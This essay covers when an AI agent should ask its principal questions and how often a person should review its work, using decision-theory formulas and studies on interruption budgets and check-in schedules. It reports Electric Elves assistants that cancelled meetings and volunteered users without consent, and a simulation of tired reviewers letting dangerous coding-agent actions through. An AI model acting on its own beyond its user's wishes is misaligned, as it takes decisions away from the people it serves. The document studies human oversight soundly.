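The longer version takes perhaps half a minute more to read, and that time counts when an agent decides whether to ask at all. But if the short version leads her to reply "which country?" and return to her paper, the agent has to interrupt her again, and she loses about 6 minutes. The longer version therefore saves her time on average if it prevents a second interruption more than one time in twelve.

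A request to delete the 4,000 rows should end differently. If nobody replies, the agent should leave the rows in place, and it should explain in the request that the rest of the merge will go ahead without the deletion.

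## When a question is worth asking

A well-written question still takes about 6 minutes of the researcher's time, so the agent should ask only if her answer is likely to save her more than that. Designers of software assistants have used decision theory to make this comparison since the 1990s.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated from its wording how likely they were to want their calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar.

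The best choice depends on that probability and on what each mistake costs. Suppose the costs, in seconds of the person's time, are these:

| | She wants the calendar | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 (she opens it herself) | 0 |
| Ask | 5 | 5 |
| Open the calendar | 0 | 20 (she closes it) |

If p is the probability that she wants the calendar, she loses an average of 30p seconds when LookOut does nothing, 20(1 − p) when it opens the calendar, and 5 when it asks. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below about 17%, open the calendar when p is above 75%, and ask in between.

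Horvitz points out that these thresholds depend on the person's situation. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar or question is more distracting. Doubling both penalties, to 40 seconds for the calendar and 10 for the question, means LookOut should ask only when p is between 33% and 75%. If she is in a hurry, opening the calendar herself is a greater burden, so LookOut should offer help at lower probabilities. Users could set the penalties or the thresholds themselves. Horvitz studied how long people liked to read a message before LookOut offered help, but did not test whether choosing among the three options saved them time.

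### Guessing or asking

The agent that finds the suspicious zeros has to treat them in some way, so it must either guess how or ask the researcher. Now p is the chance that its guess is right, and a is the chance that the researcher's answer is right. The full cost of the check-in is still c, and W now covers acting on a wrong answer as well as on a wrong guess.

If the agent guesses, the expected cost to her is (1 − p)W. If it asks, she spends c answering, and a wrong answer still does damage, so the expected cost is c + (1 − a)W. Asking is better when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

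(a − p)W > c

The left side is the time that asking saves her on average, before subtracting the interruption. With W at 60 minutes, the results are:

| | a | c | Saved if p = 0.7 | Saved if p = 0.9 | Ask if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, full cost counted | 0.95 | 6 minutes | 15 minutes: ask | 3 minutes: guess | 0.85 |
| Attentive, only the answering counted | 0.95 | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes: ask | 3 minutes: ask | 0.925 |
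| Tired, full cost counted | 0.75 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes: guess | None: guess | 0.65 |

The second row shows what happens if a designer mistakenly relies on response times in the agent's log. An agent that is 90% sure would then ask, and each such question would take 3 minutes more of the researcher's time than it saved. The third row shows that when she is tired, the agent should not interrupt her even with a fairly serious doubt, or better, should hold the question until she has had a break.

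The experiment with Anthropic's testers suggests that people answer less carefully as requests multiply. If so, each question also makes later ones less useful. Suppose one question lowers the chance of a right answer to each of nine later questions by one percentage point. She then loses another 5.4 minutes on average, which nearly doubles c.

In other circumstances, a question takes less of her time. At a breakpoint, where c might be 3 minutes, a question is worth asking up to p = 0.9. If the agent is already sending her a message, adding a one-line question takes about a minute, so it can include doubts up to p = 0.93. It should still list them separately, because asking several things at once was the most common fault when Pu and colleagues had a language model classify the faults in agents' questions.

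High stakes don't always justify a question. If W were 40 hours, the agent should ask an attentive researcher whenever it was less than about 94.8% sure. But if she is right only 75% of the time and the agent is 80% sure, asking doesn't help however large W is. Suppose the zeros have only two possible meanings, and she and the agent choose different ones. If their errors are independent, the agent's guess is still more likely to be right, by 57% to 43%, so it should keep that guess. Her disagreement would be useful only if the agent could respond in some other way, such as by checking the original questionnaire.

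The formula also relies on the agent accurately judging how likely it is to be right. If it estimates a 90% chance of being right but is right only 70% of the time, it will guess, and she will lose 9 more minutes on average than if it had asked. If it asks when it really is 90% likely to be right, she will lose only 3 more minutes on average than if it had guessed.

When asked to delete 4,000 rows, the agent can again choose to do nothing. If tidying up the rows later would take her less than 6 minutes, the agent should leave them in place and not ask.

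### Choosing among several questions

A real task raises many doubts, each with several possible answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language models, based on a principle from the 1960s. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to be once an answer is known. Their agent works as follows:

1. It estimates how likely each thing the user might want is, and picks the action that would do best on those estimates.
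2. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers and how likely each one is.
3. It works out which action it would choose after each answer, and how much better the result would be on average.
4. It subtracts the cost of asking, asks the question with the largest gain, and starts again. If no question gains more than it costs, it acts.

An answer that couldn't change the agent's action has no value. Suppose an agent thinks a researcher is equally likely to want "Turkey" or "Türkiye", and she could change the spelling in a minute. Asking would save her less than half a minute on average. If the agent is 85% sure of a guess that would take her 40 hours to repair if it were wrong, asking would save her about six hours on average. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below 80% would ask about the spelling but not about the 40-hour guess.

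Dong and colleagues tested their method with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, predicting which flight a user would prefer, and shopping from an incomplete request. They made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. With the same penalty per question, their agent kept asking about an illness for several rounds after an agent that used a confidence threshold had stopped. Their agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each condition.

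It did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animals and illnesses, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05 points. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 scored by never asking. An agent with accurate estimates should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so this one probably overestimated what the answers were worth, although chance could also explain the result. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

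Their agent also chose from prepared questions with fixed answers, and every question counted as an equal burden. For a person who is getting tired, the tenth question is a greater burden than the first.

### When nobody answers

All these calculations assume that the principal replies. In 2000, the designers of Electric Elves, a set of assistants at the University of Southern California, learned what can happen when people don't. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how each member of a research group had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch. Its hardest regular task was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but Friday couldn't keep asking.

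At first, Friday learned from examples what its user would decide and when the user wanted to be asked. When it asked, it waited for as long as the reply took, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided by itself. This caused new problems:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples.
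- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

The time limit had forced Friday to decide exactly when it knew too little to decide well. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a planned sequence of steps. Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no reply came, wait again, and only then decide alone. To choose a sequence, it compared four things:

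- how good the user's decision and its own were likely to be
- how likely the user was to reply by a given time
- what the delay cost everyone else
- what it cost to buy more time, for example by postponing the meeting

Users took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their office computer, an hour when it reached their handheld device, and two days when it was about giving a presentation. In its calculations, Friday assigned a higher penalty to phoning someone than to showing a box on their screen. The penalty for postponing a meeting also rose each time, and Friday could never postpone a meeting four times. Users could forbid actions such as moving a meeting to lunchtime or deciding without them in the last five minutes.

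Scerri and colleagues also worked out that an assistant should stop waiting and decide for itself once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. For the question about the zeros, with p = 0.7, the researcher's answer is worth 15 minutes more than the agent's guess. Suppose she loses a quarter of a minute for each minute the agent waits, and her reply is 30 minutes away on average, however long she has already been silent. Further waiting then loses her 7.5 minutes on average, so the agent should keep waiting until she replies. If she took two hours on average, waiting would lose her 30 minutes, and the agent should guess straight away.

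A time limit on her reply, like the limit on holding a question for a breakpoint, is useful only if something changes while the agent waits. If the merge needs the Chile file by 11:00, it makes sense for the agent to offer to treat the zeros as refusals unless she replies by then.

Between June and December 2000, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten people. For most users, about half of the meetings were postponed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes on their own. Scerri and colleagues judged the new decisions consistently sensible, but the designers were among the users. The early failures are more useful evidence for today's agents, because an agent that guesses after a fixed wait could make the same mistakes.

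### Asking early or late

A question can also lose value while the agent works. If the researcher wants one row per household and the agent has been building one row per person, asking after an hour saves less work than asking at the start. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly that value declines.

They ran four models more than 6,000 times in all on 84 of the tasks from which Pu and colleagues had deleted information. The agents couldn't ask questions, but a message supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps an agent normally needed. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't know which file or data source to use.

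| Missing information | Nothing missing | Supplied at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

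In the tool-use tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, learning the goal 10% of the way through almost doubled the success rate, but learning it at 70% did not improve it. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so 10% means after the first or second step. The result comes from only 18 combinations of task and model.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying missing inputs helps until about halfway through a task. The evidence from the tool-use tasks is thin, because the difference between 0.36 and 0.33 is about one case in 28. In code repair, however, both kinds of information still helped 90% of the way through. In simulated office tasks, agents usually failed even with complete instructions, so timing made little visible difference.

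The results broadly fit Gulati and colleagues' explanation, based on commitment, that asking can't recover work that already depends on the answer. Nearly every step depends on the goal, while an input affects only the steps that use it. The agent should therefore settle whether the researcher wants people or households before it does anything else. The zeros affect only one of the eight files, so the agent can ask about them later if it works on the other files first.

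Asking at the very start has a drawback too, because the agent may ask about something it would soon have found out. If there is a 50% chance that a codebook in the folder explains the zeros, looking there first saves the researcher 3 minutes on average.

### How often agents ask unprompted

Gulati and colleagues also gave three models a way to ask questions in the simulated office tasks and ran each for 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages are much later than the 10% mark, which worked best for questions about goals in the tool-use tasks.

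These models are about a year old, and how often they ask varies with the set-up. Pu and colleagues used a larger selection from the same office benchmark and found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The models rank in the same order in both studies, but the rates may not hold for other tasks.

An agent that asks more questions doesn't reliably gain more from them. In the tool-use tasks, asking raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.5.

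Telling an agent how busy the user is changes its behavior a lot. Pu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 with different descriptions of the user, 300 times each, and measured progress by the average share of a task's checkpoints it completed.

| What the agent learned about the user | Questions asked | Progress gained by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
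| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting beside it to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

When the agent knew nothing about the user, it asked 62 more questions than when it thought the user was very busy, and it gained 6.6 points, or about one point for every nine extra questions. When it thought the user was waiting beside it, it asked another 80 questions and gained only 2.3 more points, or about one for every 35. We would expect this drop if the agent can tell roughly which doubts matter and asks about those first. The result comes from one model on one set of tasks, but the researcher could try the same thing by telling her agent that she is writing until noon.

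### Interruption budgets

An interruption budget is a cap on the number of questions an agent may ask during a task. The agent doesn't have to estimate p or W, which it may do badly. But it may use its last question on a small doubt and have none left for a large one.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested budgets with eight models on simulated shopping and customer-service tasks. They first needed a measure of what questions cost the user, because a plain count treats a useful question and a pointless one alike. Their cost for each question is:

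cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores without seeing the user's reply. A question scores high on v only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent couldn't find it in the conversation or look it up.

Each question therefore adds between 1 and 3 units of burden. Suppose the agent asks the researcher to confirm that the file called "chile" is the one from Chile. The question is perfectly easy to read (r = 20) but has no value (v = 0), so it adds 2 units. "How should I handle the zeros?" might have r = 10 and v = 9, which adds 1.6 units. On this measure, the question about the file is the greater burden, although it takes less time to answer.

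Two professional annotators checked the measure by reading pairs of conversations. In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions but different costs. When the annotators saw a difference, they judged the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone predicted their judgments about as well, at 74%, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance, at 57%. Pointless questions seem to have made conversations tiring much more than long questions did.

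But the annotators were reading the conversations, not answering the questions in the middle of other work, and a customer in a support chat is already paying attention to it. The measure therefore leaves out the time needed to get back to other work, which is three quarters of c for the researcher.

Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation on average. Budgets of one to three questions had these effects:

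| Budget | Cut in attention cost | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Reward is the benchmark's score for how well the agent did the task. Agents that never asked anything already earned about 72% of the full reward, so in the third column question budgets seem to reduce reward only slightly. The last column counts only the reward that asking added, and a budget of one question loses half of it.

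Whether that trade is good depends on how much the user's attention is worth. The questions that a three-question budget ruled out had earned about 1.8 points of reward, out of 100, per unit of cost. If each unit took 6 minutes of the researcher's time, those questions would be worth asking only if she valued a successful job at more than about five and a half hours of her time. The merged survey data might just be worth that much to her, but a daily sales report would not.

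The best question budget also varied by model. At the value Zhang and colleagues assigned to attention, the three models that gained most from each question did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. In telephone support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions without a limit and gained 5.5 points from them, while OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. So a budget that suits one model could be wrong for its replacement.

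Only a hard limit reliably reduced the number of questions. Telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by just 16%. A method adapted from Dong and colleagues didn't cut it at all, but this only partly tests their rule, because the adapted method compared the cost of a question with how much the agent would learn about the user, not with how much the result would improve. Under the same limit, having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the cost by a further 13% with little loss of reward.

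Budgets worked less well on research tasks, where the user held between 2 and 20 hidden clues and revealed one per question. Budgets of one to eight questions reduced the attention cost by only 16% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points. In the shopping tasks, agents learned only 31% of what the shopper wanted even with no limit on questions. When a task depends on many things that only the user knows, asking too few questions can be the bigger problem, and a tight budget makes it worse.

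Zhang and colleagues did not count mandatory confirmations and identity checks toward the agent's limit on questions. The researcher should also exempt the agent's request for permission to delete 4,000 rows, because agents in the experiment that had used up their questions carried on without asking. The experiment's limit applied to a short conversation, so it doesn't show how many questions suit a six-hour job. An agent allowed three questions for the whole day would also have to decide in the morning whether the zeros matter more than anything it might find later.

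Language models played the users in all of these experiments with budgets, and the results depended on how the simulated users behaved. With GPT-6 Astra and a budget of one question, checking questions against the user's earlier answers raised the reward by 11.7 points when the simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. A budget may also keep real people's answers from getting worse as they tire, which these experiments couldn't measure because simulated users don't tire.

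## How often an agent should check in

An agent can ask only about doubts it has. If it reads one country's monthly incomes as yearly ones and has no reason to suspect a mistake, it will never ask about them, however large its interruption budget. The researcher will find the error only if she looks at the work, so the agent needs to show it to her at intervals, and someone has to choose how long those intervals are.

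Engineers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1970 Thomas Sheridan published a procedure for working out how long the supervisor of an automatic process should wait between looks. At each look, the supervisor resets the controls using the best information available, then leaves the process alone. Sheridan estimated in advance how much each look would improve the controls, which is the value of information applied to timing.

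People don't seem to find the best interval by instinct. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, asked people to predict a randomly varying signal, and penalized them for each look at the signal and for any error in their predictions. People tended to avoid long intervals between looks even when long intervals were the best strategy. Supervising an agent is very different from predicting a signal, but the result is a reason to calculate the interval instead of relying on intuition.

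### The basic rule

A hospital's standby generator can break months before anyone needs it, and nobody will know until a test or a power cut. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, collects results on how often to test such machines. In the standard model, each test has a fixed cost. The machine fails at a random time, and the loss then grows every hour until the next test.

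An agent that has misread the incomes is in much the same state as the broken generator. It keeps working, and whatever it builds on those incomes is wasted. The rule for agents needs four quantities:

- T is the time between checks, in hours.
- λ is how often the agent goes wrong without noticing, per hour of work.
- c is the full cost of one check-in, in hours of the researcher's time.
- w is what an hour of misdirected work costs, also in hours of her time.

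If she checks every T hours, the checks take c/T of each hour. An error is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it runs for half the interval, T/2, before she finds it. Errors therefore cost λwT/2 per hour, and the total is:

hourly cost = c/T + λwT/2

Longer intervals make the checks cheaper and the errors more expensive. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λw/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

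T = √(2c / λw)

Suppose c is 6 minutes (0.1 hours), the agent makes one unnoticed error per 20 hours of work (λ = 0.05), and each hour of misdirected work wastes an hour of the researcher's time (w = 1). The best interval between check-ins is then √(0.2/0.05), or 2 hours.

| Time between checks | Checks, minutes per hour | Errors, minutes per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12 | 0.75 | 12.75 |
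| 1 hour | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 hours | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 hours | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 6 hours | 1 | 9 | 10 |

In the six-hour job she would check after two, four and six hours, and lose 36 minutes on average. If she checked every half hour, she would lose about 77 minutes, nearly all of it to the checks.

The table also shows that an interval half or twice the best length raises the total by only 25%. Because λ is under a square root, misjudging the agent's error rate by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two. If a designer counted only the 1.5 minutes she spends answering, and so set the interval at one hour, she would lose 9 extra minutes over the job.

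The square root also limits how much a better agent helps. If the agent goes wrong a quarter as often, the best interval is 4 hours, so she checks half as often, and the total falls from 6 minutes an hour to 3. Shops have long used a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at a time. A larger order means fewer deliveries but more goods on the shelves.

The rule is an approximation because it assumes that an error between two checks is unlikely. *Inspection Policies* gives an exact condition for the lowest expected cost up to the first failure, which in the symbols used here is e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λc/w. For the researcher, this condition gives an interval of 1 hour 58 minutes, so the square root is accurate enough in this case.

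### Where the numbers come from

Of the numbers in the rule, c is the easiest to estimate, and w is harder than it looks because it should include only costs that grow while an error runs. If the researcher needs 20 minutes to explain a mistake to the agent no matter when she finds it, those 20 minutes don't affect the best interval. The W of 60 minutes used earlier was for an error that ran for about five hours. If all of that cost had built up steadily, w would be only 0.2, and the best interval would be about 4.5 hours. A w of 1 is reasonable if she is close to a deadline and the lost hours of the agent's work matter to her as well.

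Someone supervising an agent can't directly observe λ, the hourly rate of unnoticed errors. The best she can do is record the errors she finds at each check. OpenAI found that more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help, but this is only a rough guide to λ. If half of all six-hour jobs needed a correction, λ would be about 0.12 and the best interval between checks about 1.3 hours. Some of that help may have been answers to the agents' own questions, though, which would make λ lower. For cases in which nobody knows the chance of failure, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* derives a more cautious schedule, the one whose worst possible result is least bad.

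The error rate may also change during the job. *Inspection Policies* describes Keller's method for this case, which sets the number of checks per hour at any moment to √(λw/2c), using the value of λ at that moment. Suppose the agent is four times as likely to go wrong in the first hour as in later hours, because it is still working out what each file contains. She should then check twice as often in that hour, so once at the end of it and every two hours after that.

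Machines usually get worse with age, so textbook schedules space the checks closer and closer together. In one worked example, the first check comes after 206 units of time, the second 102 later and the third 85 after that. Agents might also get worse during a long job, or they might make most of their mistakes at the start. This probably depends on the job, and the researcher can find out only by recording when each error began.

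### Checks that miss errors

The analysis so far assumes that every check catches every error, but the researcher could glance at the merged table at two o'clock and miss the problem with the incomes. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves the general problem of scheduling tests that take time and can miss a failure. A simpler calculation shows the main effects, though it doesn't come from the inspection literature and relies on an assumption made for convenience.

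Let r be the chance that a check catches an error that is already there, and assume that each check is independent of the ones before. An error waits T/2 on average for its first check. Each check that misses it adds another T, and the average number of misses is 1/r − 1. The error therefore lasts:

average duration = T/2 + T(1/r − 1) = T(1/r − 1/2)

If she catches half of all errors at each check, an error lasts one and a half intervals on average, instead of half an interval. Errors then do more damage before she catches them, so on this assumption she should check more often.

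The assumption that she misses errors at random may well be wrong. If yearly and monthly incomes both look plausible in that country, she will probably overlook the mistake at four o'clock for the same reason she overlooked it at two. Suppose she always catches some kinds of error and never catches others. Extra checks then don't help with the kinds she misses, so only the kinds she catches count towards the best interval, which becomes √(2c/rλw).

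| Share of errors caught (r) | Best interval if misses are random | Best interval if the same errors always slip through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 50% | 1.2 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 25% | 0.8 hours | 4 hours |

A low catch rate alone is a poor argument for more checks. It is a reason to check more often in the middle column, where she misses errors because she is hurried and looking again may help. But it is a reason to check less often in the right-hand column, where the summary she reads doesn't show the errors and she needs a different one. Real errors are a mixture, so neither column is right by itself.

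### Checks that tire the person making them

Frequent checks may lower r. Anthropic's testers became less likely to block a dangerous command the more prompts they had seen, and the researcher may review the work less closely at her sixth check of the day than at her first. The effect on the best interval depends on how quickly her care declines as checks become more frequent. Two invented curves illustrate the range. In both, τ is the interval at which she catches half of all errors, set here to one hour.

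With a gentle decline, r = 1/(1 + τ/T). With a steep one, r = 1/(1 + (τ/T)²).

| Time between checks | Errors caught, gentle | Total cost per hour, gentle | Errors caught, steep | Total cost per hour, steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 33% | 15.75 minutes | 20% | 18.75 minutes |
| 1 hour | 50% | 10.5 minutes | 50% | 10.5 minutes |
| 2 hours | 67% | 9 minutes | 80% | 7.5 minutes |
| 4 hours | 80% | 10.5 minutes | 94% | 8.25 minutes |

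Under the gentle curve, the average error lasts T/2 + τ. Tiredness adds an hour to every error whatever the interval, so it makes supervision more expensive but leaves the best interval at 2 hours. The fact that people get tired therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent should check in less often.

Under the steep curve, the average error lasts T/2 + τ²/T, and the best interval becomes:

T = √(2c/λw + 2τ²)

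For the researcher this is √6, or about 2.4 hours. The effect is the same as if each check took 9 minutes of her time instead of 6. Unlike before, once the interval is below about 1.4 hours, shortening it further makes errors last longer, which would leave her worse off even if the checks took none of her time.

No one has measured which curve better describes people supervising agents. The testers declined as the number of prompts grew, which doesn't show how people recover when prompts are further apart.

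Emre Turan's simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* applies a similar idea to choosing how many actions to send to a person for permission. Turan labelled 125 actions of a coding agent as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and had a language model score how risky each one was. The simulation allowed actions below a chosen score and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every bad action up to a set number of requests, called the capacity. Each request beyond that lowered the chance of catching a bad action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

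| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, a reviewer who sees every action lets more dangerous ones through than a reviewer who sees about two thirds of them. When Turan assumed a reviewer who never tires, and counted letting a forbidden action through as 50 times worse than a needless request, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent the reviewer almost every action.

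Turan states that the result follows from an assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a person could take a break after the fiftieth request. The 64% is specific to this collection of actions. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, so two thirds of them (83 of 125) needed approval or were forbidden. In the researcher's job, where nearly every action is harmless, the safest share would probably be far smaller.

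### Checks between the steps of a task

The square-root rule spaces checks by the clock. Many agents work in distinct steps, some riskier than others, and a check can go after any of them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to put the checks in a task of this kind. They began by watching eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks each, such as booking a hotel or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When an agent had finished, people usually went through the same cycle:

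1. Confirm: they compared the result with what they had wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it was wrong, they read the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first wrong step.
3. Correct: they told the agent what it should have done.
4. Redo: they waited while it repeated the work from that step onwards.

Seven of the eight people disliked seeing the work only at the end. One said that the agent had wasted time on something far from the request, and that an earlier stop would have allowed a clarification. Even these attentive people missed an error in five of the 40 runs.

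Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a model of expected time. Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step 3 and the next check might come after step 7. The model adds up the following:

- the time to confirm the result at step 7
- if steps 4 to 7 are all correct, the expected time for the rest of the task from step 7
- if one of them is wrong, the time to read through the steps up to the first error, the time to redo the work from there to step 7, and the expected time for everything after the last correct step

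It weights each case by its probability, calculated from the chance that each step succeeds. It leaves out the time to explain the correction, because the person has to spend that time no matter when the error is found. A computer can then solve the problem by dynamic programming. It starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each earlier point.

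In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the schedule clustered checks around four middle steps when those steps were only 75% reliable. When every step was 70% reliable or worse, it put a check after nearly every one, and when every step was 99% reliable, it left only the check at the end. Zhou and colleagues also propose revising the reliability estimates as the work goes on. An agent that starts with a record equivalent to nine successes and one failure has an estimated reliability of 90%. After 20 more correct steps, the estimate rises to 29 out of 30, or about 97%, and the agent would check in less often.

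In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited pictures and played Overcooked, a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks where the model had placed them and once with a single check at the end. With the model's checks, a task took 229 seconds on average instead of 265, a saving of 13.54%. The time saved depended almost entirely on when the agent went wrong.

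| Position of the error | Change in time with checks along the way |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the checks along the way, and 7 preferred a single check at the end. About three quarters disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their flow.

Those numbers are for a very unreliable agent. Zhou and colleagues chose success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, typical of the benchmarks they reviewed. At those rates, an agent completes a whole task without an error only about a third of the time, and the shopping agent would make an error about once every 160 seconds of work, compared with once in 20 hours in the researcher's example. The timed comparison also used only runs that contained an error. In a run without one, the extra checks could only have added time. The only alternative people tried was a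 single check at the end, so the experiment is better evidence for having some checks along the way than for this particular placement.

The larger gap, for the researcher's purposes, is that the participants had nothing else to do. They watched a screen that told them the agent was working, and the agent was carrying out steps for 78% of the measured time. The model counts all of that as the person's time, but it has no term for other work that a check interrupts. For someone writing a paper while the agent runs, it therefore overstates the time lost to a redo and understates the time lost to a check.

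In the image-editing simulation, confirming took 10 seconds, reading one step 3 seconds and redoing one step 10 seconds, and each step failed 9% of the time. A rough calculation from those figures, using the reasoning behind the square-root rule, gives a check about every four steps. If each check also took the 4.5 minutes that the researcher needs to get back into her paper, the interval would be about 22 steps. The whole task has only 16, so she would do best to check once, at the end. The model could account for this extra time by adding it to the time for confirming, and Zhou and colleagues found in their simulations that slower confirmations made checks less frequent.

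### Whether the gaps should widen

Since early errors do the most damage, it's tempting to put more of the checks near the start. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, prove that this is right under certain conditions. They consider an agent that produces a piece of work in a fixed number of stages, such as the sections of a report, and a person who can review it a fixed number of times. Their result is that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on. It depends on five assumptions, which in plain terms are:

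- What the person wants from later stages doesn't depend on the drafts the agent writes between reviews.
- The agent drifts from what the person wants in the same way after every review, whether early or late.
- A review removes a fixed share of the error in the stages since the last one.
- The drift grows with every stage since the last review.
- Each review takes more effort than the one before, because there is more to read.

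The best spacing of reviews depends mostly on the last assumption. Luo and Ding show that if reviews took no effort, the best gaps between them would be equal, give or take one stage. If the effort rose very steeply, the person should do all her reviews at the very start. Between these extremes, the gaps grow longer as the work goes on. With ten stages and three reviews, for example, one choice of values puts the reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9.

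Zhou and colleagues assume that a person never has to reread a step she has confirmed, while Luo and Ding assume that she rereads the whole draft at each check. Zhou and colleagues' participants spent 38% less time on each confirmation when there were several, because they had only the latest steps to consider. Rereading everything makes sense for an essay, because a new section can spoil an old one. The researcher's eight files are more independent of each other. If she has approved the Chile file, she can skip it at the next check, and most of the argument for widening the gaps between checks disappears.

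Luo and Ding tested different schedules on two tasks, writing the related-work sections of 40 research papers and building ten web pages. Each task had ten stages. Language models served as the agent, the reviewer and the judge, which scored the result from 1 to 10.

| Reviews after stages | Gaps | Score, related work | Score, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Equal | 4.86 | 6.21 |
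| 1, 3, 6 | Widening | 4.94 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | Widening | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | Nearly equal | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | Shrinking | 5.05 | 6.58 |

Reviews clearly improved the scores. Their timing made almost no difference to the related-work sections, where the schedules with reviews differ by 0.2 points and each score has a standard error of 0.12 to 0.18. On the web pages, one schedule with widening gaps scored highest, but the other scored below the schedule with nearly equal gaps. Luo and Ding's case for widening gaps therefore depends on how much less the reviewer has to read. For the related-work sections, the reviewer read about 1,120 tokens (short pieces of text) with reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, and about 1,800 with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9, for the same quality. For the web pages, they didn't measure reading. They set the burden of each review equal to its stage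 number, so early reviews were less of a burden by definition.

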